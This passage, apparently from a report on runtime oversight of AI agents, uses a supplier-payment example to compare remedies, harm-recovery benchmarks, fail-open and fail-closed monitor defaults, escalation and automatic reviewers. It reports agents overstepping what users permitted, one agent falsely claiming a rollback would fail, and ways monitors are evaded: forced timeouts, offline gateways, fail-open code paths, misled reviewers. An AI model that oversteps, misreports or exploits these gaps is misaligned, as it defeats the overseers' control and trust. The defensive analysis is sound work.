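The company would still have duties afterwards, such as reporting the payment and trying to recover the money. These are hard to express in the 2006 logic, because its inference rule turns any duty triggered by a breach into a remedy for that breach. A rule against the payment and a rule requiring the company to report it would merge into a chain in which the report makes up for the payment. ODRL handles this case better because the company can leave the remedy off the prohibition and write the report as a separate obligation.

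If the remedy is removed, an agent whose only goal is compliance has no reason to recover the money, because doing so can't repair the breach. The report and the recovery therefore need their own deadlines and consequences.

A remedy seems reasonable for the approval rule because most unapproved payments are ordinary purchases that a busy manager overlooked. The company can deal with the reserved parts by limiting how often the remedy applies. If a refund repaired only the first two breaches in a quarter, the third would stay on the record, and $150 would no longer buy unlimited reservations.

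### Choosing the remedy after the harm

Nobody can list every breach in advance. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to find a remedy for harm they have already caused. In its opening example, an agent installs a routine software update from a server that attackers have taken over, and the computer joins a network of hijacked machines. The agent could disconnect the computer and stop the malicious process, remove the update and scan for viruses, restore the last trusted backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. These options differ in speed, thoroughness and how much of the user's work they destroy.

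Li and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. The agent starts in a harmful state and takes a series of actions, τ, which ends in some final state. A function R scores the whole series by how well it matches what people want from a recovery. The agent should follow the policy π, its method for choosing actions, that solves:

```
maximise     the expected value of R(τ), where π chooses the actions in τ
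subject to   the final state of τ is safe
```

"Safe" means that the agent has reduced or repaired the harm as far as possible, so the problem can still be solved when an email can't be unsent. The score covers the plan's steps as well as its end state. Two plans may both remove the malicious update, but the one that also deletes a week of the user's files should score lower.

To separate recovery from detection, Li and colleagues assume in their formula that a perfect detector has already labelled each state as harmful or safe. That assumption would hold for the supplier payment only after the window closes, since a manager may still approve the payment before then.

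To find out what R should reward, researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. The researchers identified eight qualities from the answers, including speed, focus, thoroughness, side effects and respect for the user's wishes. Another 230 people then rated pairs of plans on these qualities and picked the better plan in each pair, giving 1,130 judgments. A language model wrote the scenarios and the plans.

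Three qualities clearly affected which plan raters chose. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point on the five-point scale raised the odds that a rater picked the plan by about 29% for speed and about 28% for focus, and lowered them by about 27% for thoroughness. Li and colleagues conclude that people favour fast, targeted repairs. The thoroughness result comes from comparing plans with equal ratings for speed, focus and likely success, so it may reflect a dislike of long plans more than a dislike of complete repairs.

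The preferences also varied with the setting. Communication and respect for the user's wishes mattered more in scenarios about mental health support, and speed mattered more in those about traffic routing.

Raters often disagreed. Two people judged each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was only 0.15 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If raters choose each plan about half the time, two people pick the same plan in roughly 58% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values, but inattentive raters or plans of nearly equal quality could also explain it, and the study can't tell which. Asking the same people again a week later would help, since a person with firm values should give the same answer twice.

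### BackBench

Li and colleagues then built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. The tasks cover lost access, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security. Each starting situation appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with 50. In one task, an agent has shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide chat channel. A recorded solution deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right channel and explains the error.

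They compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base agent starts work immediately. In the other two, the model first writes ten recovery plans and a second model picks one. The rubric version uses GPT-4.1, with written descriptions of the eight qualities. The reward-model version uses a much smaller model that Li and colleagues trained on the 1,130 judgments. Human raters watched pairs of recordings and chose the better recovery:

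| Comparison | Gain in Elo points | Estimated share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model against base agent | 120 | 67% |
| Rubric against base agent | 75 | 61% |
| Reward model against rubric | 45 | 57% |

Elo points, best known from chess, express how often one player is expected to beat another. Both planning versions did significantly better than the base agent, but the 45-point gap between them is within the margin of error. When GPT-4.1 replaced the human raters and compared written summaries of the recoveries, the order reversed and the rubric version won about 60% of the time. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer a model trained on human judgments to a written list of qualities.

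The comparison also can't show how much either one contributes. It had no version that followed one of the ten plans at random, so part of the gain may come simply from having a plan. The scores are also relative, so they measure which recovery people preferred, but not how many of the 50 harms were gone at the end.

### Stated and chosen remedies compared

A remedy stated in advance is much easier to predict. The supplier can read in its contract that an unapproved payment leads to a refund request within seven days, and a manager can check whether the request went out. An agent that writes ten new plans after each breach may repair the same mistake differently from one breach to the next. Because raters agree so little, many of the people affected would have preferred a plan other than the one used each time.

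Remedies chosen after a violation can cover harm that nobody foresaw. The three-level chain doesn't help if the agent attaches another supplier's bank details to its confirmation email, but an agent like the one Li and colleagues tested could at least propose a remedy. However, that agent's preference for fast, targeted plans may leave damage behind. The quickest targeted repair of the $4,800 payment is to request the refund, which would leave the wrong ledger row and the list of paid invoices unchanged.

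*AIR* (2026) describes a system between the two. Its developers write rules in advance that specify a trigger, a check for an incident, and actions to contain the harm and recover from it. They describe the check in ordinary language, so one rule can cover many related incidents. The system applies the rules after each step of the agent's run and afterwards derives new rules to prevent a repeat. Like other checks that run only during the task, it would need an outside timer to catch a missed approval the next morning.

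The two approaches also differ in how much they rely on the agent that caused the harm. With a stated remedy, a separate program can carry out the refund without any input from the agent. In the BackBench tests, the model is told that it has caused harm and then writes plans to repair it. A second model picks one of the plans, but the first carries it out and decides when the repair is finished.

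BackBench does not test the main danger of this arrangement, which is that the error that caused the harm could also shape the repair. The researchers set up each harmful state themselves, and the agent gets a clear description of what went wrong. In real use, the agent's working memory may still contain the misread invoice or the attacker's planted instruction that led to the harm. The Replit agent gave bad advice about its own mistake when it falsely stated that a rollback would not work.

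Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* about systems that act and then explain and check their own work. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's actions, four a checker independent of the agent, two a recovery mechanism, and only one a way for an affected person to challenge an action. The sample was not random, and companies may have controls they do not publish, but outsiders such as the supplier can rely only on what they can see.

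The company can limit the danger by giving a different model the log but not the first agent's conversation, and asking it to draft possible repairs. A person can choose among the drafts when no stated remedy applies. The first agent can still answer questions about what it did, as long as somebody checks its answers against the bank's records.

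## Allow, block or hold when the verdict is inconclusive

At 09:02 on the first day, no remedy is due yet, but the company's system has to allow the $4,800 payment, block it, or hold it until the verdict is conclusive. Many systems use a default set in advance. A fail-open system allows an action when it has no conclusive verdict, and a fail-closed system blocks it.

### No answer, or an answer of "still open"

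A system can lack a conclusive verdict because the monitor has crashed, timed out or sent a malformed reply. The monitor may also be working properly and report that the matter is still open, as it does at 09:02 because the manager has until the next morning. Asking again helps after a crash, since the monitor may be back within seconds, but an open verdict stays the same until an approval arrives or the window closes.

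The case for failing closed goes back to the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to permit it. They argue that a design mistake in such a system tends to shut out someone who should have access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a system that permits access by default tends to let in someone who should be refused, which may go unnoticed.

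The argument works well when the monitor gives no answer. If a payment monitor crashes overnight and the system fails closed, suppliers will ask in the morning where their money is. If the system fails open, the payments go out, and nobody learns of an improper one without checking the log.

Strict refusal can also stop many harmless runs, though. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that refuses calls that lack authority and calls whose effects it cannot determine, such as a general shell command or a market order without a price. In a replay of recorded runs, the system would have stopped a call in 76.2% of 1,862 harmless runs and in 72.6% of 3,577 attacks, most often for missing authority. On these recordings, a stopped call therefore gave almost no indication of whether the run was an attack.

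*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the two defaults only for errors in the enforcement software, such as a failure to reach the policy store. It also requires a third entry in the records, "unevaluated", for actions on which the monitor reached no verdict. Suppose the monitor was down for 100 of the company's 1,000 payments, and 45 of the other 900 broke the rule. The violation rate among the checked payments is 5%. Counting the 100 unchecked payments as compliant would lower the rate to 4.5%, and counting them as violations would raise it to 14.5%.

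Failing closed also works only if the monitor intervenes before the call. Some monitors check only the tool's result. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that these can withhold the result from the agent but can't prevent the action. In the supplier payment example, such a monitor would hide the bank's confirmation after the money had been sent, and the agent might conclude that it should pay again.

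| Default | The monitor gives no answer | The monitor reports that the verdict is open |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | The payment goes out unchecked | The payment goes out, and the company learns the verdict later |
| Fail-closed | The system refuses the payment until the monitor works again | The system refuses a payment that a manager might have approved at 15:00 |

### Why neither default works for later events

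Suppose the company also requires a supplier's receipt after every payment:

```
receipted(P) :- payment(P, Amount, T), receipt(P, S), S > T.
violation(P) :- payment(P, Amount, T), not receipted(P).
```

If a rule documents payments by requiring a receipt for each one, a fail-closed monitor will block every payment the agent proposes. The monitor finds no receipt when it checks the call, because the supplier sends one only after it has been paid.

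If the system fails open instead, the rule above never stops anything. The rule has no deadline, so the monitor can never report a settled violation. If the agent makes 50 payments on the first day and no supplier sends a receipt, the system allows all 50.

A deadline limits the damage, and a shorter one leaves less time for unchecked payments to build up. If the agent makes five payments an hour, a one-hour deadline exposes the first missing receipt after about five payments, while a one-working-day deadline allows about 50. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, classes "an alarm fires within k steps" as a rule about the past because a monitor can check it by looking back after k steps.

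Agent-C, the solver-based system from Kamath and colleagues, effectively fails open on such rules, since it blocks a call only if no continuation could obey them. It avoids one source of inconclusive verdicts by restricting its rule language. Kamath and colleagues explain that a rule may refer to a tool's output only in later steps, so the output of an allowed call can't by itself turn a compliant trace into a violation. The company couldn't use this language to make a payment's validity depend on the confirmation that the same payment returns.

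Holding doesn't help with the receipt rule either, because a held payment produces no receipt. Holding an action helps only if the event that settles the verdict can happen before the action, as a manager's approval can.

### Comparing the expected costs

A default ignores how likely a violation is and how much it would cost. The company can compare the three choices with four estimates:

```
p    the chance that the action proves to be a violation
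H    the loss from a violation after the best available compensation
B    the benefit lost by blocking an action that would have been fine
d    the cost of holding the action until the verdict settles

expected cost of allowing     p × H
expected cost of blocking     (1 − p) × B
expected cost of holding      d
```

Allowing is cheaper than blocking if `p × H < (1 − p) × B`. Collecting the terms in `p` gives `p × (B + H) < B`, so the condition becomes:

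```
p < B / (B + H)
```

Suppose that blocking a legitimate payment costs the company $40, perhaps in lost discounts and staff time. If the supplier would never return the $4,800, allowing the payment is cheaper on average than blocking it only when the chance of a violation is below 40 / 4,840, or about 0.8%. If a refund would reduce the loss to the $150 fee, the threshold rises to 40 / 190, or about 21%. The refund therefore lets the company accept a chance of a violation about 25 times as high.

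Holding beats allowing when `p × H > d` and beats blocking when `(1 − p) × B > d`. With a holding cost of $5, the figures are:

| | Nothing recoverable, H = $4,800 | Refund less a fee, H = $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing beats blocking | Below 0.8% | Below 21% |
| Holding beats allowing | Above 0.1% | Above 3.3% |
| Holding beats blocking | Below 87.5% | Below 87.5% |
| Expected cost of allowing at p = 5% | $240 | $7.50 |
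| Expected cost of blocking at p = 5% | $38 | $38 |

If managers fail to approve 5% of payments, the company should hold the payment under the conditions in both columns. With the refund available, holding saves only $2.50 over allowing. If the supplier charged $10 for the delay, it would be cheaper to pay at once and request a refund in the few cases where no approval arrived.

Holding can also be too expensive at every value of `p`. As `p` rises, allowing costs more and blocking costs less, so the cheaper of the two costs the most when their costs are equal. That maximum is `B × H / (B + H)`, or about $32 with the refund. If a day's delay costs more than that, the company should always allow or block the refundable payment rather than hold it.

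The value of `H` depends on whether the compensation works. If there is a 10% chance that the supplier refuses any refund, the expected loss is 0.9 × $150 + 0.1 × $4,800 = $615, and the threshold for allowing drops from 21% to about 6%. A company that sets `H` to the fee alone will allow too many payments.

The value of `p` changes during the day because silence is also evidence. Suppose managers eventually approve 95% of payments and 90% of those approvals arrive by 18:00. If there is still no approval at 18:00, the chance that none will come has risen from 5% to:

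```
0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 34%
```

At 09:02, allowing a refundable payment was better than blocking it, but by 18:00 this was no longer true, even though nothing had appeared in the log. A system that holds payments should therefore repeat the calculation at intervals, using the remaining cost of delay as the new `d`.

`d` is usually much smaller when the monitor returns no answer. If the monitor restarts within two minutes and the delay costs ten cents, holding a refundable payment is better than allowing it whenever the chance of a violation is above 0.07%. The system should normally hold the payment and ask the monitor again.

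### Estimates that can mislead

A company may not know `p` well enough to use a threshold of 0.8%. Even 100 consecutive payments with timely approval would not establish that the rate of missed approvals is that low, because a run like this would occur almost half the time at a true rate of 0.8%. The company would need about 360 consecutive timely approvals to say with 95% confidence that the rate was below the threshold.

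The agent's own confidence is a poor guide when the verdict is inconclusive. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) asked language models to propose changes to computer systems and state how confident they were. About 87% of the proposals fell into the highest of ten confidence bands, and the ratings separated safe from unsafe proposals little better than chance. The main tests used small models that run on local hardware, but two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did no better.

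Two checkers may also make the same mistake. Suppose the company uses two language models to check payments, and each wrongly passes 5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would pass the same bad payment only 0.25% of the time, which is below the 0.8% threshold. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a similar assumption of independence on 6,000 retail and financial tasks, using two copies of one model and scoring the results with ordinary code. The copies failed 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed 36.3%. Of the tasks that at least one copy failed, both failed 90.0%.

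With the same overlap, the company's two checkers would both pass a bad payment about 4.7% of the time, well above the threshold. In the experiment, one agent handed its work to the other, so some errors may have spread from the first to the second. But copies that worked separately also failed together far more often than expected by chance. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the association between their failures. Choosing that model from another vendor made no consistent further difference.

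If an attacker can make the monitor time out, a payment that times out can be much more suspicious than an average one. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is an attack and the attacker always causes a timeout, perhaps with an enormous invoice. If one in 1,000 honest payments also times out, then 10,000 payments will include one attack and about ten honest timeouts. The chance of an attack is therefore about 9% for a payment that timed out, compared with 0.01% for payments in general. A company that uses the general figure would let the timed-out payments through, including the attack.

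*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines what a calibrated monitor can guarantee. If the monitor's decisions don't affect what the agent proposes, statistical theory gives the best possible trade-off between false blocks and missed violations. A company can choose a threshold that limits the error rate, but sometimes the only threshold that meets the limit blocks everything. Once a block changes the agent's later proposals, recordings made without the monitor may no longer show the trade-off. Calibration on harmless runs doesn't hold against attackers, because they can rewrite an action until the monitor scores it differently.

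### ShiftGuard: checking the right condition

The system can sometimes avoid choosing between allowing and blocking by checking something more specific. Suppose the supplier's record changes while the payment is on hold. A colleague may have added a note, or the supplier may have closed its bank account. A system that detects only that the record has changed can't tell these apart, so if it fails closed, it blocks the payment in both cases.

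ShiftGuard, the test system that Zheng and colleagues built, compares several guards that check an action at the moment it takes effect. Applied to the supplier payment, three of them would work like this:

| Guard | What it checks | Colleague adds a note | Supplier closes its account | Somebody updates an unrelated record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global epoch | Has anything changed? | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
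| Version | Has this record changed? | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Condition | Do the stated requirements still hold? | Allows | Blocks | Allows |

The researchers implemented sixteen operations in the PostgreSQL database, including restarting a failed job, deleting a file and granting somebody access. A second program changed the data just before the write, sometimes making the operation unsafe and sometimes leaving it safe. When the change was benign, the global-epoch guard blocked 100% of writes, the version guard 80% and the condition guard none, with 1,600 trials per guard. All three guards prevented every unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared, whereas writing without a guard was unsafe in 45.5% of all trials.

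A version guard blocks whenever the record has changed, so the 80% is the share of benign changes that touched the record. The researchers set that share themselves, so the figure is not an estimate of what a company would experience. In a busier test, with sixteen programs writing at once and 70% of the changes benign, agents safely completed 77.8% of their attempts with the condition guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the global-epoch guard.

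The condition guard fails when its list of requirements is incomplete. The researchers tried five hazards that the list didn't cover:

- another record had started to refer to a file that the agent was about to delete
- the approval for an access grant had expired
- somebody had already published a newer version of the data
- another replacement of the same password or key was under way
- no computing capacity was left for the job

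The condition guard let all five hazards through in every trial. The version and global-epoch guards stopped three of them, because those three changed the record itself. The new reference and the missing capacity were stored in other tables, so every guard missed them.

A version guard can therefore be worth using despite its false blocks. Consider only the changes after which all the declared requirements still hold, and let `u` be the share of these that involve an undeclared hazard. The version guard blocks all such changes and loses an average of `(1 − u) × B` per change, while the condition guard allows them all and loses an average of `u × H`. The condition guard loses less if `u < B / (B + H)`, which gives the same thresholds as before. For an unrecoverable $4,800 payment, the company should prefer the version guard if more than about 0.8% of such changes involve an undeclared hazard.

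Adding the missing requirement is better, but it may take more than one extra line. When the researchers added a check for references to the file, it caught those already in the database but missed every one that another program was adding at the same moment. The check became reliable only when both programs had to lock the file's record before proceeding. The company would face the same problem if it kept its list of approvals and its payments in different systems.

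A version guard also needs the software, rather than the agent, to record the version number. When the guard used the number in the agent's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a number other than the one they had seen. If the record happened to advance to that number, the guard found a match. There were no unsafe writes when the software recorded the number itself.

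### What the agent does after a block

A blocked agent may simply try again. Zheng and colleagues tested four messages after a block, in situations where no retry was safe:

| What the agent learned | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A requirement had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
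| Which requirement had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The guard still has to catch the remaining retries, but a clear message greatly reduces their number. This is an example of Ray's point that blocking changes later proposals. If a company measured its monitor with one message, the figures would be misleading for a system that used another.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that can pass a proposed call, block it, or return feedback so that the agent can correct it. The agent can retry up to a fixed limit, after which the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. This works for a missing parameter, which the agent can supply, but not for an open verdict on the supplier payment. The agent could use up every retry by 09:03, and retrying doesn't make the manager's approval come any sooner. The guard should instead return "wait", along with the event or time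 that will settle the verdict.

### Defaults in current products

Products differ on what to do when a check fails, and often on whether a check can leave the matter open at all:

| Product | If the check gives no usable answer | If the matter is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Allows the action by default | Can ask for human approval, which is off by default |
| OpenAI's guidance for cybersecurity agents | Advises developers to block | Advises developers to pause for approval |
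| Kubernetes admission webhooks | Reject the request by default | Have no such answer |
| Gemini CLI's optional policy checker | Allows the action | Can ask the user |

DefenseClaw checks coding agents' prompts and tool calls through a separate program called the gateway. Cisco's *Fail modes*, in a version from May 2026, describes separate settings for a gateway that can't be reached and one that sends a malformed reply. Both fail open by default, with a warning. Cisco reasons that disabling a developer's tools every time the gateway restarts would be worse than a brief gap in inspection. The configuration Cisco gives for a standard installation also leaves human approval off.

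For a strict production system with a single customer, Cisco recommends blocking on malformed replies but allowing actions when the gateway is unreachable. An attacker who can take the gateway offline would then get past the check. Cisco recommends blocking in both cases only for regulated systems with several customers. That matches the cost comparison if missed violations are very expensive there, but a company shouldn't choose by type of installation alone, because a purchasing agent on a developer's laptop can still send $4,800.

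OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* treats the two cases separately. For cybersecurity work, it advises developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk actions for a person's approval, and to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. These checks are not a default, so developers have to build them into their own applications. OpenAI's toolkit makes long waits practical. A developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the program can then save the paused run and resume it when the decision arrives. The company could use this to hold the payment until 15:00, with its own timer for the deadline.

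Kubernetes, the cloud platform that STRATUS repairs, can send each proposed change to an outside program, called an admission webhook, before accepting it. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the webhook has ten seconds to respond by default, and 30 at most. If it fails to respond, Kubernetes rejects the change unless the administrator has chosen to ignore such failures. The webhook must return true or false, so Kubernetes has no way to represent a decision that stays open until the next day. Its statistics do distinguish rejections caused by a failed webhook from those the webhook returned, which helps an administrator find out why work has stopped.

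Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* says rejection is still the default in more recent versions, but warns that it also stops legitimate changes while a webhook is down. If two webhooks must each approve the other's restart and both fail, neither can start again. For webhooks that modify requests, the guide recommends failing open, which lets requests through when the webhook fails, and checking the final result with a separate validator. Similarly, if a purchasing system's program for filling in missing invoice details fails, the system could let the invoice go forward, as long as a later check stops incomplete invoices before the agent pays.

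Add-ons can override a platform's default. KEDA, a tool that adjusts computing capacity, registers its webhooks to fail open, according to *Admission Webhooks*, a documentation page for an older version. An administrator who knows only the Kubernetes default would expect them to fail closed.

The code can also turn a failure into an approval before any default applies. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on its reply. In Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, an optional checker asks a model whether a tool call complies with the security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the checker returns "allow". Two later guards would block the call if the checker reported an error, but they receive an approval, so neither blocks it.

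Weng and colleagues found 146 faults in which a missing or invalid reply led to a default or passed as a normal result. These faults occurred at 128 of the 496 places, in 30 of the 40 systems. The researchers judged 23 of them technically exploitable, and fixing the fail-open behaviour would have blocked the attack, even partly, in only one. These faults are common, but it would be wrong to count every one as a way to bypass a policy.

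A setting may also have no effect. DefenseClaw still has an older option for each type of agent, which defaults to "closed", but Cisco warns that the scripts that intercept calls ignore it. An administrator could therefore see "closed" in the configuration while the system fails open. Before relying on any of these settings, the company should stop its monitor on a test system, propose a payment and check whether it goes through. It should then repeat the test with the monitor returning a malformed reply, and again with a valid but inconclusive one.

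## When to ask a person, and what the person decides

Software can hold the supplier payment, send it or request a refund, but it can't supply the manager's approval. At some point the system has to hand the case to a person, which is called escalation. Each request takes some of that person's attention, so the company should decide in advance which cases are worth escalating.

### Conditions for escalation

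| Condition | Why a program shouldn't settle it alone | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| The action is irreversible and the verdict is open | No later remedy can correct a wrong guess | The confirmation email is ready, but nobody has approved the payment |
| The deadline has passed without an answer | The log looks the same whether the manager refused, forgot or was ill | No approval by 09:02 the next day |
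| A compensation has failed | The program has nothing else to try | The supplier refuses the refund |
| A rollback would erase somebody's later work | One person loses work either way, and the program can't tell whose matters more | A colleague has since marked the invoice "disputed" |
| The remedy costs more than a set limit | The company authorised the remedy because it expected it to be cheap | The supplier wants a fee of $2,000 instead of $150 |

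A crashed monitor is not on the list, because the system can usually hold the action and ask the monitor again.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a further condition, based on the coding agent's behaviour. In auto mode, a second model checks risky actions. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. A similar rule could help when a purchasing agent proposes the same refused payment three times, because the agent may be following an attacker's instruction and another refusal wouldn't reveal that.

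Adding more conditions for asking a person does not necessarily make the process safer. Bhatia and Neuman point out that asking too rarely causes visible harm, while asking too often only looks safe, because it trains people to approve without reading.

### Before release, before compensation, after the fact

A reviewer can still prevent the effect of an action before it is released. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people should focus their attention at this point when an action is hard to reverse, and that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message records consent too late. Only six of the 63 documents in their audit showed clearly where such checkpoints were.

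The company's payment rule deliberately accepts late consent, so an approval only determines whether the payment stands.

Before a compensating action is taken, the reviewer has to choose between losses. A manager who would never have ordered the goods might still keep them once they have arrived, because returning them costs $150 and annoys the supplier. If the window has closed, keeping the goods doesn't repair the breach, and the company should record both the breach and the decision not to reverse the payment.

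A review after the fact can find violations that no monitor flagged, though it can't stop them. The reviewer reads a sample of old traces and changes the rules or the agent's permissions. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, described below, in such a review almost two months after it happened.

### The request at hour 20

Reviewers often get too much information or the wrong kind. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that sends the reviewer the complete interaction history and all the guard's feedback once the agent has used up its retries. Bhatia and Neuman object that detailed logs suit an investigator working months later, whereas a user under time pressure needs a short summary of what has finished, what the system has undone, what is pending and what is irreversible. OpenAI advises developers to give the reviewer the exact proposed action and only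 the context needed to judge it.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that a summary can also mislead by leaving out the decisive step. The company should therefore have ordinary code, rather than the agent, fill in the request from the log and link each line to its log entry.

Suppose the agent paid the $4,800 at 09:02 and nobody has approved it 20 hours later. The request might read:

```
action             paid supplier 31 $4,800 for invoice 117, yesterday 09:02
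account            matches the supplier list
rule               above $1,000, a manager approves within 24 hours
missing            the approval
time left          4 hours, until 09:02 today
if you approve     the payment stands
if you refuse      refund request, correction email, reversing ledger entry
what will remain   a $150 fee; the supplier has read both emails
also affected      the list of paid invoices made yesterday at 11:00
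if nobody answers  payments to this supplier stop; refund request at 09:02
```

The line about the account matters because the manager has to judge both whether a form is missing and whether the payment was proper. If the account had appeared only in an email, the request should show that instead, and the manager should probably call the bank at once.

After one manager refuses, another could still approve before 09:02, so the violation isn't yet certain. But a later approval is unlikely, and the company gains little by waiting for one, so it can request the refund immediately.

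Hour 20 falls at 05:02, so if the managers start work at 09:00, only two of the remaining 240 minutes are working time. The company should count the time left in working hours, send the first request on the previous afternoon, and keep the 05:02 request for a manager on call.

Waiting until late afternoon also spares the managers many needless questions. At the approval rates assumed earlier, about one large payment in seven would still lack an approval at 18:00, and a third of those would never get one.

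If the first manager doesn't answer, the request should go to a second. After that the system needs a default, and the right one depends on what has already happened:

- A payment that the system is still holding should stay held, and the system should delete it when the window closes.
- If the money has gone, the system should request the refund at the deadline, provided the fee is within the limit the company set.
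- If the only remaining step is irreversible or above the limit, the system should contain the harm and keep asking.

Silence should never count as approval. Claude Code ends the run if it needs a person and has no way to ask one. This is sensible before an action, but it does nothing about a payment the bank has already made. Bhatia and Neuman consider the absent user an unsolved problem, especially when a task has passed through so many agents that no one person understands all of it.

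### How often reviewers catch a dangerous action

Anthropic has published two approval rates for Claude Code. An earlier figure was 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed and only 3% of individual requests, so they seem to engage more when they can see the whole task. (Some of those rejections were presumably requests for a better plan and had nothing to do with safety.)

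Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

To measure errors directly, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The same commands then went to Anthropic's automatic reviewer:

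| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made them worse, but it can't be the main reason they missed so many, because they missed about five out of six even when they were fresh.

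The study probably exaggerates how bad people are at this. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and they may have assumed a test environment was safe. A manager who answers for $4,800 of the company's money has more reason to read. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Still, a company would need good evidence of its own before assuming its managers catch most bad payments. It could get some by occasionally inserting a fake invoice.

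Shi and DiFranzo cite research showing that an interruption helps only if it makes people think about the decision. For the payment, the company could ask the manager to enter the invoice's order number, which is harder to do by reflex than pressing a button.

### Automatic reviewers

The case for putting a model in front of the person is partly that it doesn't get tired. The block rate of Anthropic's reviewer stayed the same however long the session lasted. The other advantage is that people see far fewer requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They illustrate its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions:

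```
10,000 actions
   9,280 stay inside the sandbox, a restricted area, and need no review
     720 go to the automatic reviewer
         713 approved
           7 denied
               4 continue by a safer route
               3 stop and ask the user
```

Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Trębacz and colleagues estimate the reduction at roughly 200-fold. On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

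But an automatic reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. Both companies use their own models for both the agent and the reviewer, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks.

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. The agent had presumably misread the request in the same way.

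That kind of error would be serious for the payment rule because the rule is entirely about consent. A model might accept a manager's "looks good, let's get these paid" from last week as approval for invoice 117. The company can prevent this by having code check for an approval entry with the right payment identifier, so no model has to interpret a conversation.

Anthropic shows the reviewer only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. It removes the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls to keep the agent from persuading the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests this worked better than showing the reviewer everything, but it means the reviewer can't tell where a value came from. So the reviewer couldn't distinguish the genuine payment from the attack in the two banking runs that Kekatos and colleagues compared. A rule that follows values through the trace could tell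 them apart, so the two checks complement each other.

Ambiguous cases are much harder than the obvious ones in the tester study. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of Anthropic's system on 128 scenarios in which it was unclear what the user had permitted. The system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, many of them edits to project files, which it allows without asking the reviewer. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so 81% is not a rate to expect in ordinary work, but unclear cases are the kind a company escalates.

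In the tester study, a person behind the automatic reviewer would have caught little of what it missed. People blocked six of the 116 commands that the reviewer had let through, about 5%. Showing every command to both the reviewer and a person would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw just a few requests a day might do better than these testers, but nobody has measured this.

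Both companies advise against relying on the automatic reviewer alone. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands, and add that a model with hidden aims could write a request that looks harmless. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the feature changes who reviews a request but grants no new permissions. In the supplier payment example, an automatic reviewer could check invoices against orders and put the doubtful ones at the top of the manager's list, but it couldn't approve the payment unless the company changed its rule.

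### When stopping correctly leaves the user worse off

Bhatia and Neuman's main argument concerns what happens after a monitor detects a violation and ends the task. In their apartment example, the user forfeits the deposit if the application isn't completed. After the payment, the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. The monitor correctly detects that this exceeds what the user permitted and ends the task.

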